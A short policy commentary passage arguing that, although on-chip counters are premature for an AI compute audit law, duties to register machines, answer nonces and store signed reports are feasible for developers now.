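Ansari advises lawmakers not to impose duties that depend on tools nobody has built, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. That is a good reason to keep on-chip counters out of an audit law for now. The advice doesn't apply to a duty to register machines, answer nonces and store signed reports, which a developer with suitable servers could begin to meet this year.
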